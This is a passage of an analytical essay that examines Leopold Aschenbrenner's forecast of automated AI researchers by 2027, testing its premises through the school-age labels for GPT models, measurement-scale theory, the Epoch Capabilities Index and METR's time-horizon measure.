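# Whether a second jump the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4 would yield automated AI researchers

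## The argument from one more jump

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released them in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and each could do far more than the one before. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a second advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would come by the end of 2027 and could produce models able to do the work of AI researchers. The forecast matters because such models could then help build their own successors.

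### Three models in four years

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Without separate training for these tasks, GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation and summarising. OpenAI withheld the model because it feared malicious uses, and released a much smaller one instead.

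GPT-3 was the same kind of program as GPT-2 on a larger scale. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while GPT-3 had 175 billion and was trained on about fourteen times as much text. GPT-3 was also better at picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Participants in the discussion on which the paper is based found it remarkable that this improvement came merely from a bigger model and more data, and several expected further gains from much larger models. Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the same expectation.

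GPT-4 could write and debug fairly complicated code, solve hard problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and outscore most high-school students on their own exams.

### The essay

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Before that he did research on economic growth, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's notice for a talk he gave there. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety research document, and OpenAI considered this a leak of sensitive information, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then founded an investment fund focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and launched it alongside a 165-page essay, *Situational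 Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. He has therefore had a financial stake in the forecast from the beginning, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The claim comes from "I. From GPT-4 to AGI", the opening chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that models could take over the jobs of AI researchers and engineers by 2027. He means by the end of 2027, since his projections cover the four years after GPT-4. He adds that this doesn't require believing in science fiction, only in "straight lines on a graph". Later chapters cover what would follow, including superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and a contest between states to control it, all of which depends on automated researchers arriving first.

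### Orders of magnitude, effective compute and unhobbling

The lines are straight because Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, five are a factor of 100,000, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. He counts this way because, as he reads the record, models improve by a fairly steady amount each time the inputs to their training grow tenfold.

The most obvious input is computation, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is easy to estimate when a developer publishes the details. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations.

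Raw computation understates progress because algorithms also improve. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, adopting it is equivalent to keeping the old algorithm and using ten times the computation. *Effective compute* combines the two kinds of progress by multiplying them. For example, using ten times the computation with an algorithm ten times as efficient increases effective compute a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (OOMs).

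On this scale Aschenbrenner puts the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 OOMs. For the four years after GPT-4 he expects 3 to 6 more, with a best guess of about 5. To give a feeling for the size of that, he supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train. A leading company in 2027 could then train a model as good as GPT-4 in about a minute. (Three months contain some 130,000 minutes, so the arithmetic works.)

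His range for future growth in inputs is wide. At the lower end, they would grow by three OOMs, a factor of 1,000. The smallest estimate for the first jump is 4.5 OOMs, a factor of about 30,000, so the inputs would fall short of a second jump by a factor of about thirty. His best guess and much of the range around it imply another jump of the same size, but the lower end does not.

These totals leave out what Aschenbrenner calls *unhobbling*, which lets a model use abilities that, in his view, it mostly has already, without requiring a larger model. He points out that most people would fail at hard mathematics problems they could solve on paper if they had to answer with the first thing that came to mind. Language models had worked under that handicap until a few years earlier, and writing out their reasoning step by step removed it. Other unhobblings include giving a model tools, such as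 a web browser, and training it on human ratings, so that it tries to answer the question rather than just predict internet text.

The gains from unhobbling can be large. Aschenbrenner cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on a set of tasks that required a model to act on its own. GPT-4 completed 5% of them as a bare model, 20% with the additional training in OpenAI's released version, and nearly 40% with further training, tools and supporting software. Aschenbrenner saw no good way to convert such gains into OOMs, so he treats them as an addition to the growth in effective compute. He expects unhobbling, which turned text predictors into chatbots in the first jump, to turn chatbots into *drop-in remote workers* in the second. These systems could take over computer-based jobs, and an employer could onboard them like new employees, because they could get to know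 a workplace, stay with a project for weeks and operate a computer as a person would.

### Five premises

Aschenbrenner doesn't lay his reasoning out in numbered steps. It can be put like this:

1. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler.
2. By the end of 2027, the inputs to training will grow by about as much again.
3. Equal growth in inputs brings an equal gain in ability.
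4. A smart high-schooler plus the same gain is an expert.
5. An expert-level model, once unhobbled, is a drop-in remote worker and can automate AI research.

Most of the chapter's numbers support premises 2 and 3, the ones about inputs and what they buy. The reasoning behind premise 3 fits in one line. Let *C* stand for effective compute and *A* for ability, and suppose that

*A* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*)

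where *a* and *b* are constants. Multiplying *C* by 100,000 then adds 5*b* to ability, and it adds the same 5*b* whether the starting point is GPT-2 or GPT-4. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks one can forecast by counting OOMs. He is more careful than the formula, and says that the extrapolation is only rough and qualitative.

People dispute both premises over things like chip supply, electricity and how much text is left to train on. Even if the inputs grow on schedule and ability grows with them, as it did before, it is still an open question whether the result would be an AI researcher. The answer depends on whether the school-age labels accurately describe the first jump, whether a second gain of the same size would turn a student into an expert, and whether an expert model could do a research job. The following sections test these three premises, numbered 1, 4 and 5.

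Aschenbrenner gives these three much less support, and some less than others. He admits that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but still finds the school comparison informative. He offers almost no support for the step from high-schooler to expert. He asks where crossing the same gap once more would lead, says that no one should be surprised if it leads "very, very far", and concludes that it will likely produce models better than PhDs and the best experts in a field. That conclusion may be true, but he states it without a measurement or a worked comparison, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

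Aschenbrenner gives a fuller defence of premise 5, which leads from expert model to researcher. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or met the team, but who will be useful after a month. He suspects that a drop-in remote worker needs a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4. If so, some automated remote workers could arrive well before expert-level models, and premise 5 would depend less on premise 4 than the numbering suggests. But AI research is harder to automate than most remote work, and expertise presumably matters there.

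If one of the premises is false, one more jump is not by itself a reason to expect automated researchers, though they could still arrive soon in some other way.

### What would count, and what could go wrong

Aschenbrenner complains that people have watered down "AGI" to mean a really good chatbot. He defines it as a system that could fully automate his job or his friends' jobs, one that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". The word *fully* excludes a system that writes all the code and runs all the experiments while a person decides which experiments are worth running.

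He doesn't use this definition consistently. In one place AGI means models as smart as PhDs or experts that work beside people as coworkers, which is a lower bar because human researchers keep their jobs. In another it means systems that can automate nearly every job that can be done remotely, which is a much higher bar. His larger argument depends on models being able to do the work of an AI researcher. He reasons that once they can, they can remove any remaining obstacles to automating everything else. He can therefore allow that robotics may take longer, and that regulation may slow the spread of AI in medicine and law, without giving up the forecast.

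He also lists ways it could fail, and discusses a shortage of data at greatest length. The largest models already learn from much of the internet, and he cites research in which repeating the same text stopped helping after about sixteen passes. Past that point, extra computation helps little unless someone finds a new way to train models. He guesses that the companies will find one, but sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls. Unhobbling might also stop early, leaving expert chatbots but no expert coworkers, or the long trends might break. But a breakthrough in letting models think for longer could bring AGI sooner than he expects.

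A data shortage or a broken trend would undo the premises about inputs and their effects, and chatbots that never become coworkers would undo premise 5. But the list omits the case in which inputs and abilities grow as forecast and the models still fall short of expert level, because the distance from student to expert was greater than the distance from preschooler to student. Aschenbrenner comes closer to this case in an addendum to the chapter, where he says that nobody knows how many OOMs AGI will take, and that if this decade's growth isn't enough, AGI "might be a long way out".

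### Two strengths of claim

The chapter's forecast is cautious in some places and confident in others. In the cautious passages, AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", another jump "very well could" lead there, and readers should take the possibility extremely seriously. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notice from September 2024 repeats the phrase "strikingly plausible". But the chapter also contains the sentence "We are on course for AGI by 2027", followed by the claim that these systems will be able to automate basically all cognitive jobs.

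These claims need different evidence. Aschenbrenner attaches no probability to "strikingly plausible", and a one-in-five chance would arguably be enough to justify the phrase. If 2028 began without automated researchers, that would refute the claim to be on course but would hardly refute the claim of plausibility. The addendum makes a weaker claim than either, which is only that the *modal* year for AGI, the single most likely one, should fall around the later part of this decade, and that people can reasonably disagree about the median. Someone could accept this and still think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2035.

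For this reason, critics and defenders of the essay are often arguing about different claims. A critic who says that school grades can't show that AGI is on its way is answering the confident version. A defender who replies that Aschenbrenner only called it plausible is defending the cautious one, so the two may not disagree about anything. People can make a similar mistake when they check which predictions came true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker*, who counts among the successful predictions that AI would outperform even PhDs at intellectual tasks. That prediction concerns the expert in premise 4, and a model can beat PhDs at the tasks people set it and still be unable to do a researcher's whole job.

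In early December 2026, Aschenbrenner's date is still a little over a year away, so his forecast has not failed, whether or not models have already made the second jump. He has not softened it. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026), which draws on other outlets' coverage, reports that he told his investors in a letter dated 24 November that superintelligence will arrive in 2028. A Chinese account of the letter, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), reports that he expects 2027 alone to bring two to six years of progress at the pace of 2024, with a median of about three, because he thinks AI has begun to speed up its own development. His fund's largest holding in an unlisted company had been Anthropic, one of the companies whose success his forecast implies.

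## Comparing language models with growing children

Aschenbrenner uses a graph to illustrate the premise that GPT-2 was a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler. It shows years on the horizontal axis, effective compute on the left axis, and the school-age labels on the right. He supports each label with a paragraph of examples and a few pictures of what impressed people at the time.

### The evidence for each label

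He lists some of GPT-2's embarrassing failures and a few successes. When someone asked for its ten favourite animals, the model numbered the list up to five, then went back to three, and included "Cockatiel with scales". Its summary of an article was barely better than three sentences picked at random. But it could answer basic reading questions, it wrote a half-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, and the best of its ten attempts at a paragraph about the Civil War was passable. This mix of abilities doesn't sound like a child of any age, since most four-year-olds can count to five but hardly any can write a paragraph about the Civil War.

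Aschenbrenner compares GPT-3 to an elementary schooler because it could do simple, useful tasks after seeing a few examples. He mentions correcting grammar, doing very basic arithmetic, and writing stories, poems and a little code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports some of the tests behind this comparison. OpenAI's researchers told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked for a sentence using the word. The model wrote one about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went outside for ice cream. It also corrected faulty English, though it dropped the word "cheap" from a sentence about renting a house cheap.

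Other results in the same paper don't fit the label well. GPT-3 got 65.2% of a set of SAT analogy questions right, while college applicants averaged 57% and an eight-year-old would do badly. People did barely better than chance at telling its short news articles from human ones. Yet the researchers noticed that it had trouble with questions an eight-year-old would answer well, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

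The label for GPT-4 has the most evidence behind it. Aschenbrenner says the model outscores the vast majority of high-schoolers on "everything from AP exams to the SAT". The SAT is an American college admissions test, and AP (Advanced Placement) exams cover college-level courses that students take in high school. The scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and most of them support his claim. GPT-4 got 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics and 710 in reading and writing, which put it near the 90th percentile in both. Of fifteen AP exams, it earned the top mark of 5 on nine and a 4 on four. On the two English exams it got a 2, the same as its predecessor GPT-3.5, which put it between the 8th and 22nd percentile in English literature.

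His claim about competition mathematics is weaker, because GPT-4 only partly fit the description. In early 2023 it got about half the problems right on MATH, a set drawn from high-school contests. That is a respectable score, given that a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%. But on the AMC 10, a contest for students up to tenth grade, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150. A blank answer sheet would have earned 37.5, because the contest gives 1.5 points for each unanswered question. On the AMC 12, which is for older students, GPT-4 scored 60, around the middle. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so models have long passed this part of the description.

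A footnote in the essay says that these tests aren't in the training data, which differs slightly from OpenAI's account. According to OpenAI, a minority of the exam problems were in GPT-4's training data, so the company scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower result. That seems fair, and it makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation for the high scores.

The choice of exams matters more. OpenAI's list also includes a simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, and the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, where it reached the 99th percentile. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was below the 5th percentile. Depending on which of these results is used, GPT-4 could be called a promising law graduate or a beginner. "Smart high-schooler" is an acceptable average, but no actual student has such an uneven profile.

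### What would be impressive in a child

Aschenbrenner is open about how he chose the first two labels. He describes GPT-2's abilities as "what would have been impressive for a preschooler", and says much the same, with a "perhaps", of GPT-3 and an elementary schooler. So he took the best things people had seen each model do and asked at what age a child would impress us by doing them.

Writing as well as a child doesn't show that a model has the child's other abilities. If a four-year-old wrote a sensible paragraph about the Civil War, we would be amazed, because she must have learned to read and to stick to a subject, and picked up some history. We would also expect her to do well at many other things we hadn't seen her try. GPT-2 produced its paragraph after training on a huge quantity of internet text, and we can't infer from it whether GPT-2 could count.

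It is easy to confuse a model's ability with how much it impresses people. The New Atlantis, summarizing Aschenbrenner's argument, says GPT-2 did "as well on computational tasks as a preschooler", which is a claim about ability that his wording doesn't quite make. But his argument needs something like it, because he asks where "the intelligence gap" between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would lead if models crossed it again, and a gap in how impressed people were wouldn't help answer that.

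He also switches methods partway, from asking what would be impressive in a child to comparing GPT-4's test scores with those of real students. GPT-3's analogy score would have placed it above college applicants if he had compared scores for that model too. Under the earlier method, GPT-4 would have needed a higher label, because its bar exam result would be astonishing in a high-schooler. The size of the first jump therefore depends partly on his measuring its two ends differently.

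Comparing language models with a growing child creates an expectation about what comes next. Aschenbrenner remarks that AI is developing at about three times the speed of a child, and that "Your 3x-speed-child just graduated high school". The arithmetic is correct, since a child takes about thirteen years to get from preschool to the end of high school and the models took four. But we expect an eighteen-year-old to become a competent adult because we have watched many others do it. We haven't watched any earlier language models develop past this stage, so the comparison can't justify a similar expectation about them.

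Children also develop through their own learning. A preschooler is bad at almost everything an AI researcher does, but she can learn, and to some extent she can notice what she doesn't know and try to find it out. GPT-2 couldn't do this, and its successor was a new model that OpenAI trained separately. Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers at the far end of his scale to learn from their experience. His preschooler label therefore describes a model that lacks an ability central to childhood, and the later labels don't indicate when models would gain it.

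### The critics' examples

Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) objected in *AGI by 2027?* to labeling GPT-4 a smart high-schooler. He said the model was ahead of a bright student at some things and behind at others, and that it did "very few reliably". He wouldn't hire it as a lifeguard or to work in a restaurant or grocery store, even if it had a robot body. He wrote that smart high-schoolers often do original work, such as science fair projects, and that as far as he knew GPT-4 did none on its own. He also thought that putting computation on one side of the graph and human abilities on the other presupposes the conclusion.

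In *Where AI predictions go wrong* (Vox, 2024), Kelsey Piper called the right-hand axis "completely invented". She thinks GPT-2 isn't particularly equivalent to a preschooler in any respect, and that GPT-3 was much better than elementary schoolers at most academic tasks but much worse at learning a new skill from a few exposures. The sword-swinging sentence is consistent with this, because GPT-3 could use the new word only while the definition was in its context. A child can still use a new word hours after learning it. Piper finds the sceptics overconfident too, because she has often seen models do what someone had just declared impossible.

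In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Trent Kannegieter (2024) called the high-schooler label a leap of faith and gave the longest list of failures. Models couldn't drive, do accurate arithmetic with long numbers, or handle customer service for a car dealership without a disaster that went viral. They invented legal cases and suggested thickening pizza sauce with glue. If they were as smart as high-schoolers, he argued, they would already be doing far more of the jobs that high-schoolers do.

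Some of these examples don't count against Aschenbrenner's forecast. Driving, lifeguarding and stacking shelves are physical jobs, and the forecast covers only jobs that people can do remotely. One can still object to comparing a model with a high-schooler when it can't do these summer jobs.

Other claims were true in 2024 but no longer are. Kannegieter reported that GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic never exceeded 10% on numbers with five or more digits. A model that can run a short program now gets such sums right at any practical length. He also cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one into another, and applies it to a new grid. In July 2024 the best AI system scored 43%, while the human average was 84%. That December, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, announced that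 OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% when allowed a lot of computation. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on the public practice puzzles, which the rules permitted. ARC's makers have since moved on to harder sets. Marcus's point about original work is also weaker now that AI systems have helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

The invented legal cases and the dealership chatbot are harder to dismiss. Both involved desk work, so they count even if the claim covers only remote jobs, and a single success can't refute a complaint about how often models fail. (The glue example came from Google's search summaries, so it is little evidence about GPT-4.) Reliability matters in research because later work builds on earlier results. But error rates can fall, so a critic who relies entirely on them has to keep checking whether they have.

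*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* also lists reasoning failures. It says that AI companies might fix them as soon as they read about them, and that later models' success on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" that they can reach AGI. This is partly right, because a company can patch a known weakness without improving anything else. But if success on these tasks would not be evidence for AGI, failure is evidence against it only if there is a further reason to think that the failures reflect a fundamental limitation.

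### Telling a hobble from a missing ability

Aschenbrenner answered much of this in advance. He calls the comparison with children "highly imperfect", and grants that GPT-4 is much better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks and can't do others. He attributes most of the gaps to the constraints that unhobbling removes. "The raw intelligence is (mostly) there", he writes, but the models of 2024 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly didn't think before answering, and could hold only short exchanges. On this view, the critics' examples reflect GPT-4's setup much more than its intelligence.

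This reply is probably right about some of the gaps, but one can make it about any gap. Someone who makes it can count a model's successes as evidence of intelligence and attribute every failure to hobbling. The reply is worth little without an observation that would differ depending on whether the model was hobbled or lacked the ability.

One such test is to keep the underlying model fixed and change only what surrounds it. The METR results that Aschenbrenner cites come close to this. The success rate rose from 5% to nearly 40% on the same GPT-4 base model, so the base model must already have had some useful ability. OpenAI reported that additional training left the model's average performance on multiple-choice exam questions about the same, whereas METR's success rate quadrupled from 5% to 20% between the base model and the released one. This fits the picture of a capable model that couldn't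 use what it had learned. It is also a problem for the labels, because the exam scores didn't reflect the large difference in how often the two models completed tasks.

Even with a fixed base model, the test is inconclusive, because further training can teach a new ability as well as release an old one. The ability was probably there before if a little training on a few kinds of task improves performance on many unrelated ones, whereas the model has probably learned something new if it needs a lot of training and the gains stay close to what it practised. With supporting software, it matters who supplied the missing part, since a plan that programmers write into the software is their work rather than the model's. Kannegieter similarly argues that giving a model access to the internet doesn't make it better at judging which information to trust.

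These tests give different results for the critics' outdated examples. Long arithmetic looks like a hobble, because people also use calculators for it, and the model needed only a calculator and the ability to tell when to use it. ARC is harder to classify. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, which is the kind of unhobbling Aschenbrenner hoped for, and he guessed that a small amount of training might be enough. But OpenAI didn't publish how much training it used, so outsiders can't tell whether o3 learned to apply an ability GPT-4 already had or acquired a new one.

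Aschenbrenner's own account is mixed on whether models already have the abilities that long projects require. In the main text, he says the model already has most of the raw capabilities and needs only a few extra skills. In a footnote, he explains that the internet contains very little of what people think to themselves over a month of work, and that working this way "will require a new kind of training". Most people would call a skill that a model has yet to learn a missing ability, even if it turns out to be easy to teach.

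Some of the hobbles on his list are also strange to set aside when comparing a model with a student. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "does not learn from experience". A child who couldn't learn from experience would never have reached high school. Setting aside memory, learning and sustained work leaves mainly the exam results to support the label. The claim about raw intelligence then depends on whether an exam measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

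### Why an exam says more about a student

When a student does well on the bar exam, we can reasonably predict that they will be a competent lawyer. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, use this example to argue that the same score from a language model shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, not that it could counsel a nervous client or use judgment when the law is unclear. The exam doesn't test those skills in people either, but it works for them because people who have the knowledge it tests tend to have those skills too.

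Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the idea precise. Take a concept such as the haiku, a poem whose three lines have five, seven and five syllables. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function *f* that sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid examples, and *f\** is the correct one. People get haikus wrong in only a few ways. Someone might think the pattern is 5-8-5, for instance, and then all of their haikus will be wrong in the same way. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A short list of questions *S* is enough to test a person if

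for every *f* in *F*ₕ, whenever *f* agrees with *f\** on all of *S*, *f* = *f\**.

An exam can be short because nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way can get every question right. But this guarantee covers only the interpretations in *F*ₕ. A model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and then it can answer everything in *S* correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of AP questions should still get about 95% on another sample, but its score doesn't support predictions about how it will do on anything else.

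To test this, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions, and about as often when asked to edit one. It misjudged whether an example was genuine a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The result also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, which people who have taught game theory may doubt. Still, GPT-4o is closely related to the model that Aschenbrenner labelled.

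There is a standard way to ask whether a test works equally well for two groups. Psychologists require *measurement invariance*: among people with the same amount of the underlying trait, scores should follow the same distribution whichever group they belong to. In symbols, if *X* is the score, ξ the trait and *g* the group, then

*F*(*X* | ξ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ).

Equal scores needn't mean equal ability if a test doesn't measure the same thing in models and people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that test designers calibrate their questions on a particular human population, and that results don't automatically carry over even to other groups of people. The SAT's designers built it for older adolescents, so one wouldn't give it to young children, and models are much further from that population than young children are. The paper's worked example is a personality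 questionnaire, so it hasn't shown that the SAT measures something different in models. But anyone who reads a model's SAT score as a level of human ability is assuming that the test measures the same thing in both, and Aschenbrenner gives no evidence for that.

One remedy is to test the ability to acquire new skills instead of stored knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles, recommends this and warns that developers can look at a human intelligence test, solve that type of problem themselves, and write the solution into a program. GPT-4's exam results don't have that flaw, since OpenAI did no special training for the exams. But AP exams mostly reward existing knowledge, which gives a program trained on much of the internet an advantage that no student has.

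Riemer and Peter were writing about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. OpenAI's o1 model scored 8% when the exam came out in early 2025, and by January 2026 the top score was 38.3%. Riemer and Peter's objection applies equally to both scores, because it doesn't depend on finding something that models can't do. The exam's makers agree that high accuracy alone wouldn't suggest that a model can do research on its own.

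The labels are in the right order, because GPT-4 beats GPT-3, and GPT-3 beats GPT-2, on almost any test. But "smart high-schooler" has to be read narrowly, to mean roughly that GPT-4 outscores most high-schoolers on most of their exams. Aschenbrenner then treats the label as if it described a whole student, who remembers last week's lesson and will go on learning after the exam. GPT-4's scores are not evidence that it had those abilities, and a later model with better scores could still lack them.

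## What it means for two jumps to be the same size

Few people dispute the order of the three models, but Aschenbrenner asks where another jump *of the same size* would lead. That question has an answer only if there is a scale on which one can measure the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and mark off the same distance again from GPT-4.

### Order, distance and ratio

An *ordinal* scale gives only order. Places in a marathon are ordinal, because the winner may finish one second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish ten minutes ahead of third place. An *interval* scale also gives distances. Calendar years are an interval scale, because 1900 to 1950 is as long as 1950 to 2000. But the year 2000 isn't twice as late as the year 1000, since the calendar starts at an arbitrary point. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a ten-metre rope is twice as long as a five-metre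 one.

An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another, but calling two jumps the same size means comparing distances, which requires at least an interval scale.

Suppose that one model scores 1 on a test and its successor scores 10. To repeat the jump, a third model would have to score 19 if the size of a jump is the difference between the scores, or 100 if it is their ratio.

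Other answers are just as easy to get. Let *g* be any relabelling of the scores that keeps them in order, and let *z* be the score at which the second jump ends. The two jumps are equal on the new scale when

*g*(*z*) − *g*(10) = *g*(10) − *g*(1).

The second jump ends at 19 if the scores are left alone, 100 if we take logarithms, about 28 if we take square roots, and about 14 if we square them. The relabelling *g*(*x*) = −1/*x* also keeps positive scores in order, but *g*(*z*) would have to be 0.8. Since −1/*x* is negative for every positive score, no score is high enough to complete the second jump.

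Any endpoint above 10 can make the two jumps equal. If we relabel 1 as 0, 10 as 1 and the chosen endpoint as 2, and fill in the rest with straight lines, all the scores stay in order and the jumps are the same size. Someone who knows only the order of the models therefore knows only that the second jump ends somewhere above the second model. On an interval scale, the only relabellings allowed have the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, which change the unit and the starting point. Under all of these, the second jump equals the first only if it ends at an original score of 19.

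Aschenbrenner could avoid the problem by measuring the jump by what goes into training. Computation has a true zero, and if the first jump took five OOMs of effective compute, a second one takes another five. Premise 3, that equal growth in inputs brings an equal gain in ability, then becomes true by definition, because "ability" now means the logarithm of effective compute. But this doesn't support premise 4, because counting OOMs doesn't show what a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute can do. Claiming that the second gain matches the gain from preschooler to high-schooler requires measuring the models' abilities directly.

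### Prediction loss

Developers train a language model to reduce its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is −ln(*p*). Its overall loss is the average over a long text. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss is easy to measure precisely, and it falls smoothly as computation grows.

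But equal steps in OOMs produce smaller and smaller falls in loss. Suppose that each OOM of computation cuts the loss by a tenth, which is close to the trend OpenAI reported when it trained GPT-3. Starting from a loss of 3, the first five OOMs bring it down to 1.77, a fall of 1.23. The next five bring it down to 1.05, a fall of 0.73. On these assumptions, repeating the first fall would take more than eleven OOMs instead of five.

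Equal falls in loss needn't be equal gains in ability either. Most words in a text are fairly easy to guess, but a few depend on something harder, such as the result of a calculation. Suppose one word in a thousand is hard in this way, and a model raises the probability it gives the correct word in those cases from 10% to 90%. The model used to fail at these calculations and now usually succeeds, yet its average loss has fallen by only ln(9)/1000, or about 0.002. Raising the probability of every correct word from 50% to 50.1% would reduce the loss by the same amount, and no user would notice the change.

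### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One alternative is to test models on many tasks and combine the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score *p* of a model on a benchmark (a standard test) as

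*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits these numbers for all models and benchmarks together, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Raw scores can't serve as the scale because benchmarks have different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty on the index, but raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

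The index corrects for this, but only by assuming the shape of the curve. Solving the formula for capability gives

*C* = *D* + (1/α) × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

By this formula, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain as going from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. The test results alone can't establish that. Replace every capability *C* by *C*′ = *e*^*C*, and every difficulty *D* by *D*′ = *e*^*D*. The expected score is then

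*p* = *C*′^α / (*C*′^α + *D*′^α)

which is exactly the same number as before, for every model and every benchmark. The two scales fit the data equally well, but equal differences on the first are equal ratios on the second. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is a jump of 20 points, so an equal jump from GPT-5 ends at 170. If one measures capability by *e*^(*C*/10) instead, an equal jump ends at about 156 on Epoch's scale.

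Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, about 1.23 for ARC-AGI and 1.08 for WeirdML, wherever the model starts. Intervals on the index are therefore meaningful for benchmark scores, but equal intervals are not necessarily equal steps towards being a researcher. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected scores. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is also hard to measure this way, because Epoch admits a model to the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and GPT-2 would probably score close to zero on most current benchmarks.

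The choice of scale matters for more than Aschenbrenner's argument. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, measured by the company's internal version of the ECI. "Twice as fast" compares distances on the index. If a company gained 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, its pace doubled on the ECI. If each ECI score *C* is relabelled as *e*^(*C*/10), its pace went up tenfold, and if *C* is relabelled as −*e*^(−*C*/10), its pace halved. Both relabellings keep every model in the same order. METR also used other evidence, but it redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the other evidence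 supports the finding.

If one company takes a year to get from 130 to 150 and another takes six months, the second is faster over that stretch however the scale is labelled. But comparisons between different stretches depend on the labels, and a second jump by definition covers a different stretch from the first.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon comes in hours and minutes, which makes it the easiest of these measures to understand. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. Models then attempt the same tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set it out, METR fits for each model a curve of the form

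ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. (The symbols α and β here are new constants.) The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half, which is 2^(α/β). A horizon of two hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

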